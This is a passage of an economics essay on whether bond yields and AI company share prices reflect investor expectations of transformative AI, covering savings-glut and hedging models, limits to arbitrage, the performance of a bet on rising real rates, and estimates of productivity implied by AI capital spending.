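The path to that low rate is different. While spending is growing, the rate is

r = ρ + growth of owners' spending − θ × owners' spending

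The first two terms are the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, and the last represents the desire for wealth. During an AI boom, owners postpone spending to pay for new capital. The demand for investment raises the interest rate, which falls only after the owners have installed enough capital. Caballero's low rate therefore occurs after the boom, when the model has no growth.

A 30-year yield would reflect both periods. If investors expected real rates of 10% for ten years and then 1% for twenty, the average would be 4%, well above the current yield. The savings glut could hide a short or mild boom, but a decade of 30% growth would be much harder to hide.

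Caballero also finds that the economy may never reach the low-rate state. In the model, it gets there only if investors stay too optimistic for long enough to build the necessary AI capital. If they lose confidence too soon, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it started. In the May 2026 draft, Caballero added that government deficits could absorb so much saving that the low-rate state no longer exists. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how large the savings glut would be in the United States.

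### Safer government debt

So far the safe interest rate and the Treasury yield have been treated as the same thing. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron drop that assumption in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. The government repays its debt out of future budget surpluses, measured before interest payments. If faster growth raises those surpluses, investors may worry less about inflation or default and accept a lower yield, even as the safe rate rises.

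The argument relies on Congressional Budget Office estimates. If annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, but mandatory spending on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare would fall by only $43 billion. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than incomes because people move into higher tax brackets. Medicare spending depends mostly on how many people turn 65, and Social Security payments follow inflation once a person starts receiving them.

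Kung and colleagues then valued 30 years of projected surpluses under faster growth. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year raises the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, which they say would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully priced it in. An extra 0.5 points raises the value by $6.5 trillion, and public debt reaches about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. These estimates assume that the real interest rate rises about one-for-one with growth. If it didn't rise, the gains would be roughly twice as large.

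Kung and colleagues' essay is inconsistent about two figures. It puts the fall in yields at both 0.7 and 1.01 percentage points, and it gives two very different values for how strongly revenue responds to GDP. The smaller fall in yields fits the essay's other numbers better. A gain of $1.3 trillion is 4% of the debt's $32.1 trillion market value, which matches a fall of 0.7 points if investors wait about six years, on average, for their money.

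Even if the estimate is right for small changes, it cannot hold for large ones. At 0.7 percentage points for each tenth of a point of growth, three extra points of growth would lower yields by 21 points, but the 30-year Treasury yields only about 5%. Better public finances lower yields only by making investors more confident that they will receive a bond's fixed payments in full. Once investors are certain of that, further growth cannot make the bond any safer, but it would still raise the safe rate.

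The effect should also be smaller for TIPS. Kung and colleagues attribute 0.39 points of the 1.01-point fall to lower expected inflation, and TIPS already protect their owners against inflation. Most of the rest comes from a smaller term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding long bonds.

Congress could also undo the gains. Kung and colleagues note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s. Their estimates also assume today's tax system, although AI might shift income from wages, the source of most federal revenue, to profits.

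### Saving against a bad outcome

The rule's variance term already accounts for people saving in case they end up poor, but only if the risks follow a bell curve. With σ = 1, offsetting the effect of 30% average growth on interest rates would take a standard deviation of about 70 percentage points, which means spending would fall by a third or more in roughly one year out of six.

A small chance of disaster has a similar effect with far less year-to-year turmoil. Suppose someone's spending has a 95% chance of growing by 30% next year and a 5% chance of falling by 80%. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, this person would lend at about 3%, the same rate as someone certain of 2% growth. After the disaster, an extra dollar would be worth five times as much to them as it is now, and that possibility offsets most of the likely boom's effect on the rate. But if the risk continued for 30 years, there would be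 a 79% chance of at least one such disaster, so investors who believed this would hardly be confident about AI.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate the effect of a smaller boom, in which they expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. They set σ to 1 but assume that people dislike risk three times as much as the Ramsey rule would then imply. By their estimate, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points. If growth would otherwise be 2%, the safe rate would rise by about five points under the Ramsey rule without any adjustment for risk, so risk offsets roughly nine-tenths of the increase.

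People who might lose income to AI may hold bonds as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. This is probably the most ordinary reason rates might not reflect a substantial boom, since it doesn't require anyone to be shut out of the stock market. The effect is strongest when these people can't insure themselves. A worker who could buy a fund that paid out when AI replaced human labour would have less reason to hold bonds.

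### New things to buy and other people's spending

The Ramsey rule also assumes that extra spending becomes less valuable at a predictable rate as people get richer. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society that consumes only one good, horses. Its economists would find that each additional horse adds less to people's welfare, and might conclude that great wealth is hardly worth having. They would be wrong if somebody later invented other things to buy. Similarly, AI could produce medicines or experiences that make an extra dollar in 2050 as valuable as one today, even to people who are much richer. People who expected this would have little reason to borrow against their future income.

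Nicholas Decker makes a related argument, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Goods can get better as well as cheaper, as televisions have. If AI improved goods without changing their prices, a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future, and people might save more. But official statistics try to count better quality as a fall in price, so some of this improvement already appears in measured growth and inflation. Decker's argument is strongest for improvements that give people new reasons to spend.

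New goods can also lower measured growth while making people better off. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose number grows by only 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets. Measured growth therefore falls towards 1%, even though people are better off than they would have been with food alone.

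Trammell thinks machines will probably automate all production eventually, but gives only about even odds that GDP growth will ever exceed ten times its current rate. Someone could therefore expect AI to transform the economy without expecting explosive growth in measured GDP.

A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argued that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of extra spending as people get richer, significantly so, but have not reversed it. On this view, low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect advanced AI soon. The commenter agreed that much longer lives could be an exception, because people would have many more years to spend their money.

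Some people care less about what they can buy than about how they compare with others. It might seem that they would have no reason to borrow before a boom that enriched everyone equally, since their position would not change. But if average spending doubles, an extra dollar also improves a person's position by only half as much. When people care only about their spending as a fraction of the average, the value of a dollar falls in proportion to average spending, and the rule becomes

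r = ρ + g

whatever the value of σ. Growth of 30% would still imply a real rate of about 31%. This is lower than the 61% that the ordinary rule gives when σ is 0.5, but nowhere near low enough to hide the boom.

Relative spending matters more to people who expect to fall behind. Suppose a worker's spending stays flat while the average rises by 30%. If σ is 0.5, an extra dollar becomes 30% more valuable to the worker, so the worker would accept losing about 22% a year on savings. If the average rose by only 5%, the worker would accept a loss of about 4%. This strengthens Maresca's 2026 result, but only for people who can't buy shares. For anyone who can, shares in AI companies would be a much better way to keep up than bonds, which leads back to the race in the 2025 model.

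### Why extinction risk still raises rates

People in these models save because they fear for their wages, value wealth for itself or hope to buy new goods. None of these reasons to save applies if humans go extinct, so a 5% annual risk of extinction would still raise Maresca's near-zero safe rate to about 5%.

Andrews and Farboodi point out that extreme abundance could have the same effect, because an extra dollar would be worthless to people who already had all they could want. The arguments for low rates therefore assume that money remains useful after AI arrives.

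These models can't explain low rates for someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years. But they do imply that smaller risks are harder to detect from interest rates. Suppose expected automation had already pushed the safe rate to zero. An extinction risk of 3% a year, which amounts to a 60% chance of extinction over 30 years, would bring the rate back to about 3%, close to the 30-year TIPS yield in August 2026.

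### How large each effect must be

If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, steady growth of 2% implies a real rate of about 3%. Growth of 5% would raise the rate by 3 percentage points, and growth of 30% by 28. The table shows how strong each mechanism would have to be to cancel those increases on its own.

| Mechanism | To hide 5% growth | To hide 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bond buyers miss the boom | Their share of all spending falls from 60% to 45% in ten years | Their share falls from 60% to 5% in ten years |
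| Owners value wealth for itself | This desire lowers the rate by 3 more points | It lowers the rate by 28 more points |
| Government debt becomes safer | Investors give up 3 points of compensation for risk | They give up 28 points |
| People save against a disaster | 5% chance each year of losing a third of their spending | 5% chance each year of losing four-fifths |
| New goods keep spending valuable | They double the value of an extra dollar every 24 years, at a given level of spending | They double it every 3 years |

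Safer government debt clearly can't offset the effect of explosive growth on interest rates, because Treasury yields don't contain anywhere near 28 points of compensation for risk. Caballero's savings glut probably couldn't either, at least at the beginning of a boom. If ρ is 4% and the rate before the boom is 2%, the desire for wealth lowers the rate by two points. That desire would have to become 16 times as strong to offset growth of 30%, compared with 3.5 times for growth of 5%. It does strengthen as owners' spending rises, but rates would be very high until it had strengthened enough.

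The first row differs because the growth itself could cause the required change. People who expect explosive growth usually expect machines to replace nearly all human labour. Without redistribution or wider share ownership, workers' share of spending could then plausibly fall to 5%. However, owners would by then do almost all the spending, and the safe rate could stay low only if they still couldn't or wouldn't borrow from everyone else.

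If investors were certain of explosive growth after 15 years, the 30-year yield would rise by more than 13 percentage points. Only a severe exclusion of bond buyers from the gains, a serious risk of disaster or an extraordinary flow of new goods could hide that increase. A 20% chance of the same growth would add only about 0.7 points, which a moderate amount of precautionary saving could cancel. Investors' greater confidence in government debt could also cancel it, if Kung and colleagues are even roughly right.

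## The view that investors have overlooked transformative AI

A bond price can reflect a belief about AI only if people who trade bonds hold one. Chow and colleagues posted their original essay, *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis), on 10 January 2023. One reader replied by asking whether anyone in the bond market had a view about transformative AI, without disputing the economic theory.

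The commenter described market prices as "aggregations of traders' cognition". On this view, stock prices are good at predicting which companies will succeed because many traders study companies' products, customers and managers, and those who do it well attract more money to trade with, which gives their judgement more influence on prices. Bond yields would be similar evidence against transformative AI only if the people who controlled most of the money had assigned it a low probability. The commenter believed they had not assigned it any probability, and predicted that a search of trading firms' internal messages for discussions of AI timelines and interest rates would find nothing. The rare trader who had thought about it, the commenter argued, could not have moved the price noticeably even by betting everything.

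If this view is right, investors in 2023 assumed that the economy would keep growing roughly as before because they had overlooked a growth explosion, not because they had considered and rejected one, and low yields reflected that assumption.

Another reader defended a narrower version. Some investors probably had a rough probability for transformative AI within five or ten years, partly because the Japanese investment company SoftBank had justified its huge technology investments in similar terms. But almost nobody had one for 30 years ahead, because traders don't expect to forecast that far any better than chance. This version does little to help someone who expects a boom within a few years, since a ten-year bond is the better test of an early boom.

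One trader tried to act on the essay by betting on higher interest rates through a December 2032 futures contract. After offering steadily better terms for nearly two months, the trader concluded that nobody was paying attention to the contract. This is some evidence of inattention, but the contract was obscure, and far more money trades in long-term Treasury bonds.

### Whether an informed trader could profit

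Several readers answered that it makes no difference whether traders consider transformative AI unlikely or have never thought about it. If transformative AI is coming soon, traders are losing money either way, and people who trade for a living have a strong incentive to look for important things they have missed. One reader argued that claiming traders had not thought about AI was the same as rejecting the efficient market hypothesis.

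The efficient market hypothesis only rules out easy profits. If traders can't profit from a correct forecast of AI, they have no reason to make one, and the market can be efficient even though its prices contain no such forecast. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an informed trader could profit from forecasting AI correctly.

In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained how a price can stay wrong even when skilled traders know it is wrong. Arbitrage here means trading that pushes a mistaken price back towards its correct value. Arbitrageurs mostly manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results because they can't easily judge the strategy. Suppose a fund bets all of its $100 million against a mispriced asset, and the price moves another 10% in the wrong direction. The fund loses $10 million, and worried clients may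 withdraw $10 million more. It then has to shrink its position just when the bet has become more attractive, and its trades push the price further from the correct value.

A trader who expected AI to raise real interest rates could have shorted long-term inflation-linked bonds and run out of capital before yields rose. The 30-year TIPS yield fell from an average of 2.48% in October 2023 to an average of 1.93% in September 2024, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Over those 11 months, the price of a 30-year inflation-linked zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity, would have risen by about 20% after inflation. A short seller with $20 of capital behind every $100 of bonds would have lost all of that capital. By 2 December 2026, the yield was 3.28%, according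 to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026), so a trader with enough capital to wait would have ended up ahead, at least before fees.

Few firms let their traders make bets that might take years to pay off. One commenter wrote that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, would make such a bet on interest rates. An employee who wanted to would have to leave and find a backer with at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

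Waiting also makes the bet smaller, because the bond gets closer to maturity. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond rose from 1.6% to 4.6% immediately, its price would fall by 58%. If the same rise came after 15 years, the price would fall by 35%. The trader could keep switching into new 30-year bonds, but would pay trading costs each time.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (Jakob, 2023) argues that a trader who bets on transformative AI and waits to be proved right ties up money while it is useful and gets it back when everyone is either very rich or dead. People who expect transformative AI could instead save less, but a few people doing so would hardly affect interest rates. Rates could therefore stay low until shortly before transformative AI arrived, unless a large share of investors became worried or hopeful enough to change how much they save.

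Chow and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. Their bet pays off when other investors change their minds, which could happen years before the AI arrives. They argued that anyone who refuses the bet on these grounds must expect AI to take over almost overnight and also doubt that investors would see it coming. But the objection does not require a change that sudden. As one reader pointed out, the winnings would be useless if investors noticed only a week before the end of the world. Another worried that a trader could get stuck after everyone open to the argument had bought in, while everyone else remained sceptical for years.

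These obstacles matter most if AI changes the world abruptly. If growth instead rose to 5% and then to 10% over several years, investors would see it in official statistics while money was still useful, and anyone who had bet on higher yields would probably profit. Limits to arbitrage are therefore a better explanation of low yields if one expects a sudden transformation rather than a gradual one.

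### Whether markets notice strange or distant events

Chow and colleagues gave two examples of investors working out things that officials had not announced. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seemed to identify the responsible company before there was definitive public information. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, while shares in producers of what the essay calls other radioactive metals hardly moved. Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organisation RAND, used these prices to identify lithium as the bomb's fuel, but RAND's leadership suppressed his paper.

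Both cases show that a few informed traders can move a price even when most people know nothing about the subject. But those traders were trading on something that had already happened and could expect confirmation fairly soon, while someone who bets on economic growth in the 2040s may wait decades for it.

Readers of the essay also argued about COVID-19, because many of them had worried about the virus before share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued for concern on 26 January, and one commenter's household was discussing emergency supplies by 6 February. Others thought investors had reacted sensibly. 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new confirmed cases. Only one participant in a mid-January forecasting tournament had thought it more likely than not that the virus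 would kill 10,000 people.

Even on the less flattering account, investors reacted to the epidemic only a few weeks late. Inattention to AI could explain low yields in 2023 only if investors were years late. But epidemics are familiar, and anyone could follow this one by counting cases. An AI takeover or growth of 30% a year is unfamiliar, and investors have no similar count to follow.

The best evidence that bond prices reflect the distant future is still the relationship between real yields and later growth. But some people buy long-term bonds for reasons unrelated to forecasting. In autumn 2021 the UK government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. At that yield, a single inflation-adjusted payment of £100 in 50 years costs about £337 today. Pension funds buy bonds like this to match the pensions they have promised to pay. Their purchases can push yields down,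 and traders who disagree have to bet large sums to push them back up.

The claim that investors have never thought about AI is harder to defend in 2026. They could have read Citrini's memo or Blockworks' coverage of AI and interest rates, and the San Francisco investors whom Halperin described were already acting on their forecasts. Some investors may still have overlooked explosive growth, because they can think about AI companies' profits without estimating how likely such growth is. But when Karger and colleagues asked economists and skilled forecasters about AI's effects, the typical forecast was for fairly ordinary growth. Although few of them were bond traders, their answers suggest that many people who consider explosive growth find it unlikely.

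### The trades that follow from disbelieving the market

Chow and colleagues made two suggestions to readers who thought the market was wrong. One, which they called "impatient philanthropy", was to borrow at low interest rates and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. This doesn't depend on investors changing their minds, because the benefit comes from spending the money before it loses its value.

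Few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government, and a mortgage is most people's only practical way to borrow a large sum for decades. The benefit of spending sooner may also be small. A reader gave the example of someone who plans to spend $5 million evenly over 50 years, $100,000 a year, and then learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. If doubling spending always adds the same amount to this person's welfare, and the interest rate is zero, the best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan is worth only about as much as spending 3% more every year under the old one. If everyone switched, the fall in saving would push interest rates up sharply. But each person loses little by ignoring the risk, which may be one reason people could believe in it and still save as usual.

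The authors also suggested shorting long-term government bonds to bet that real rates would rise. They noted that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had publicly described holding such a position. Long-term bonds suit the bet because their prices respond most strongly to yields. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond that pays $100 at maturity rises from zero to 1%, its price falls from $100 to $74.19, or by about 26%. Starting from a higher yield makes little difference. A rise from 2% to 3% cuts the price from $55.21 to $41.20, or by 25.4%.

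Chow and colleagues used a quicker approximation based on a bond's duration, which is measured in years and is roughly the percentage its price loses when its yield rises by one point. They estimated that a three-point rise would cut the value of LTPZ, a fund of long-term TIPS whose duration was 20 years, by 60%. This method overstates the loss from a large rise in yields. A single payment due in 20 years would lose about 44% if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%. They also listed funds that take the short position for their investors, including TTT, for which they estimated a gain of 162%. TTT aims to triple the short position's return each day, so its return over several years also depends on the path yields take.

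The estimate that $1 trillion was at stake comes from the same approximation. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of four years, so a three-percentage-point rise in yields would reduce their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Bonds with over ten years left accounted for slightly more than half of that loss, or about $1 trillion. This is how much bondholders would lose. Traders could make less than that, because large short sales would push prices down before the sellers had finished.

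### How the bond trade has done

The 30-year TIPS yield averaged 1.42% in January 2023, according to FRED, and was 3.28% on 2 December 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. A new 30-year zero-coupon bond would cost 42% less at the December yield than at the January 2023 yield.

A bond that a trader sold short in January 2023 would have fallen by less, because by December 2026 it had only about 26 years left. Adjusted for inflation, the price of each $100 of its final payment fell by about a third, from about $66 to about $44. The $44 assumes a yield of 3.2%, between the 20-year and 30-year figures. If the cash from the sale had earned just enough interest to keep up with inflation, the short seller would have made about $33 for every $100 of bonds sold, in January 2023 money.

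Borrowing fees could have taken much of that gain. One reader who looked into shorting LTPZ in 2023 found that borrowing its shares cost between 4% and 6.44% a year. At those rates, nearly four years of fees would have come to roughly $13 to $20 of the $33. The trade would still have been profitable, but much less so for a small investor than the rise in yields suggests.

### Why the profit does not prove the reason

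Another reader returned to the essay when US interest rates had reached a 16-year high. TTT had gained more than 60%, and the reader concluded that the efficient market hypothesis was false. The gain doesn't show this, because the hypothesis allows for lucky bets, and a bet on rising yields makes money when yields rise, whatever the reason for the bet.

In 2022, the year before the essay, for example, the 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6%, which would have cut the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 44%. Someone who had shorted that bond in January 2022 because of AI would have made more in one year than the January 2023 trader made in nearly four. Yet Chow and colleagues thought AI was a much less plausible cause of that rise than inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. TipsWatch attributes the 2026 rise mainly to inflation caused by the war in Iran, along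 with heavier borrowing by governments and companies.

A profit is still some evidence for the theory behind it if the theory made the profit more likely. Suppose someone in January 2023 thought there was a 10% chance that investors had overlooked AI and would soon notice it, and that a rise as large as the one that followed was twice as likely if this was true. Seeing the rise should increase that 10% to about 18%. A loss would have been similarly weak evidence against the theory, because investors might have taken longer to notice.

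Comparing ten-year and 30-year real yields is a more specific test, because growing expectations of an early boom should raise the ten-year yield more. Between the end of 2022 and 2 December 2026, the ten-year yield rose by 1.3 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 1.7.

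## The view that stock prices already contain a large bet on AI

Investors' hopes for AI are much easier to see in share prices than in bond yields. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.2 billion, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). At that rate, investors were paying about 46 times annual revenue, which they wouldn't do unless they expected the company to grow.

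### Share prices and spending in autumn 2026

AI companies make up a large part of the US stock market. According to Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026), technology companies, especially those focused on AI, drove the market's gains in 2026. The chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom are so valuable that their shares often determine whether the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, rises or falls. The index reached a record in October 2026 and had fallen more than 10% below it by 20 November. It then gained 5.6% in a week, closing at 7,297 on 27 November. It rose again early the next week, but a fall in AI shares on 4 December erased that increase, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

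Wachter and Wachter calculated that the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends in May 2026. That ratio is extremely high, though partly because many companies pay small dividends and use the rest of their profits to invest or buy back their own shares.

Companies are also spending heavily on AI. The table shows capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly on data centres and the chips in them.

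| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Wachter and Wachter compiled these figures from company filings and, for 2026, mostly from the companies' own forecasts, and they estimated the 2027 figure themselves. The totals are worldwide and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the forecast for 2026 is well above spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. Marcuard Family Office, a wealth manager, cites a slightly higher estimate for 2026, near $800 billion, and a Goldman Sachs estimate of just over $1 trillion for AI investment worldwide.

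### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter work out what managers would have to believe for this spending to make sense. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the hedge fund Point72. In their model, the AI sector's output Y depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before, so companies invest until the last dollar just covers its cost. Wachter and Wachter put that cost at 40 cents a year, of which 15 cents is the return investors require and 25 cents replaces equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. Under these assumptions, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, z. If companies want twice as much capital, they must think z has doubled, which would raise the output of the capital they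 already own by about 59%.

To estimate the increase, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced the quarter of the companies' capital that wore out that year. Their capital was then worth $620 billion. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion. If productivity rose by a factor x just before 2024, this money had to cover one year of ordinary replacement, an expansion of the capital to x times its old size, and three years of replacement at the new size:

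2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x]

Solving this gives x ≈ 2.7. The 15% return does not appear in the equation, so it does not affect the result. A lower replacement rate would reduce x, to about 2.2 if only 15% of the capital wore out each year.

The equation puts the whole expansion in 2024, but most of the spending comes later. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter estimate that moving the expansion to the end of the period would raise x to between 3.4 and 5.0. However, some of this spending may be preparation for AI advances that have not happened yet, which would make x smaller.

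In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter emphasised that the 2.7-fold increase applies to AI capital, not to the whole economy. That increase alone would raise US output by about 5% by 2030, which Wachter compared to the information technology boom of the 1990s. The estimate excludes any gains to other industries from cheaper AI, so the true effect could be larger.

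The model's much higher growth forecasts come from the additional assumption that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50% chance of another boom of the same size.

| Further booms by 2030 | Assumed probability | AI sector's share of output | Extra US output by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

The average increase in output across these scenarios is about 26%. Most of that comes from the assumed 50% chance of each boom, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because the spending figures imply it. Even two further booms would not produce explosive growth, because a 58% increase over seven years is about 6.8% a year, on top of ordinary growth.

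### What the price of the index adds

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter rely on share prices. Rearranging the formula for the price of a share gives the growth rate that investors must expect:

g = r − (dividend / price)

Wachter and Wachter estimate the discount rate, r, by adding an assumed equity premium of 5% to a 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7%, and round the result to 8%. Dividends are about 1% of the stock price, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation. They attribute all of this growth to AI booms, which would have to occur about once every 25 years. Their forecast that the economy will eventually grow by about 7% a year comes from this estimate.

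The forecast is sensitive to the equity premium, which nobody can observe directly. If investors required only an extra 3% for holding shares, expected growth would fall to about 4.6%. Share buybacks would lower it further, because a company's dividend per share can rise when there are fewer shares. If buybacks returned another 1.5% of the market's value to shareholders each year and the premium were 3%, total payouts would need to grow by only about 3% a year, which hardly requires an AI boom.

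Wachter and Wachter's calculation of how AI would affect interest rates and the equity premium makes it even harder to attribute the index's high price to AI. They set σ to 1, and at that value faster growth raises the discount rate just enough to leave the price ratio unchanged. Their finding that the equity premium would rise by about three percentage points assumes that AI has become the entire economy. If AI's share stayed at its 2030 level, the premium would rise by 0.03 to 0.6 points. Share prices also show no clear response to new AI model releases, so the price of the whole index is weak evidence about AI. The prices of AI companies and how much they invest are stronger evidence.

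### When a high price reflects fear

Investors can pay high prices for AI shares even if they are pessimistic about their own future. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models investors who buy these shares as insurance against losing their income to AI.

Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used AI agents to generate almost all of the paper. Chen wrote the preface and most of an appendix, gave the agents an outline and 25 tests to pass, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written. That proposition does not affect the results on share prices, which follow from the model's equations.

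In the model, a typical household trades shares on the stock market, while a separate group of AI owners holds stakes the household cannot buy. Each year there is a probability p of a "singularity", a sudden improvement in AI. In the main calibration, a singularity raises total consumption by half (η = 0.5) but halves the household's share of it (φ = 0.5), so the household's spending falls by a quarter.

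The singularity also raises AI companies' share of all dividends from 15% to 32%. Since total dividends rise by half, the dividend growth factor, Γ, is 3.2 for AI companies and 1.2 for other companies.

An extra dollar is worth more to the household after its spending falls. How much more depends on its risk aversion, γ, which Chen sets to 4. The value of a dollar rises by a factor of 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs the money, and it will pay extra for them today. The paper gives this formula for the price-dividend ratio:

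A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ]

price / dividend = A / (1 − A)

Here β is 0.96 and reflects the household's preference for spending sooner, g is ordinary growth of 2% a year, and ξ is the chance that a singularity kills everyone.

With p at 1% and no extinction risk, the formula gives a correct ratio of 13.3 for other shares but a ratio of about 76 for AI shares, which is far too high. In the formula, AI dividends more than triple in every future singularity, even though AI companies can never pay more than 100% of all dividends. The paper calls the formula an approximation and uses an exact numerical method for its results.

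| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% annual chance of a singularity is enough to give AI shares twice the price-dividend ratio of other shares. Extinction risk reduces the gap because AI shares can insure investors against a singularity only if the investors survive it.

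If the household kept its full share of consumption after a singularity (φ = 1), the same method would give about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for other shares. Dividends are the same as before, so almost all of the gap in the table comes from the household's fear of losing income. That fear also makes it accept a lower return on AI shares. With a 1% chance of a singularity, they would return about 7.3% a year on average, compared with 9.9% for other shares.

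The calibration is unrealistic in other ways. It implies a safe real interest rate of about 10%, when actual long-term real yields are about 3%. It also implies that shares return less than safe bonds on average, because the only danger in the model raises dividends. Chen's evidence from market prices is limited too. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could explain much of that. The model shows that fear could raise the price of AI shares, but not how much of today's price is due to fear.

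### How much AI capital investors can buy

Chen's result depends on investors being unable to buy the AI capital that would displace them. If they could buy the AI owners' stakes, they could share in the gains, and most of the price gap would disappear. The July 2026 version of the paper gives founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies as examples of capital that investors cannot buy.

Anthropic has since listed on the Nasdaq, so the public can buy its shares. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

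OpenAI is still private. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Anthropic's listing only partly weakens Chen's assumption. The company sold shares worth well under a tenth of its value. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, adds that its staff could sell 10% of their own shares on the first day, so most of their stakes stayed off the market. Investors also cannot buy shares in AI companies that do not exist yet.

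Many people also couldn't afford enough AI shares to insure themselves, even if every AI company were listed. In Chen's model, with a 1% chance of a singularity, $100 of AI shares pays about $3.80 a year before it and $12.10 after. A household that spends $60,000 a year and stands to lose a quarter of it would need about $180,000 of these shares to replace the lost income. The people most worried about losing their wages often own few shares, so their fears may have little effect on prices.

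### The case that prices are a bubble

AI shares might also be expensive because investors have been too optimistic. People can call the AI boom a bubble and still think the technology is useful. The internet became enormously important, but many people who bought internet shares at their peak in 2000 lost most of their money. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed at the time.

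AI companies may have less time to wait for demand than the cable companies did. Fibre-optic cable can remain useful for decades, but if a quarter of the remaining AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, less than a third is left after four years. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the five large companies own about $1.67 trillion of AI capital by the end of 2027. At 40 cents per dollar of capital, they would have to earn about $670 billion a year from it before replacement costs, compared with about $250 billion before the boom.

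The companies may also be overinvesting because they are competing for the same customers. If each expects to win them, their combined investment can be far too large even when each company's plan looks sensible. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating their calculation for each company as if it alone would survive. The productivity increase needed to justify the spending ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. These results show that all five companies expect large gains, but they don't rule out overinvestment, because the companies could still be expecting to win the same customers.

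On the conference call, Jessica Wachter argued that share prices were less detached from profits than during the dot-com bubble. Investors then valued the handheld computer maker Palm more highly than 3Com, even though 3Com still owned most of Palm. Wachter saw some companies' shares rising after superficial announcements about AI, but not price-earnings ratios as extreme as those of the late 1990s. Wachter also noted that the fibre-optic cables laid during the bubble are now in use, and that companies can also err by investing too little.

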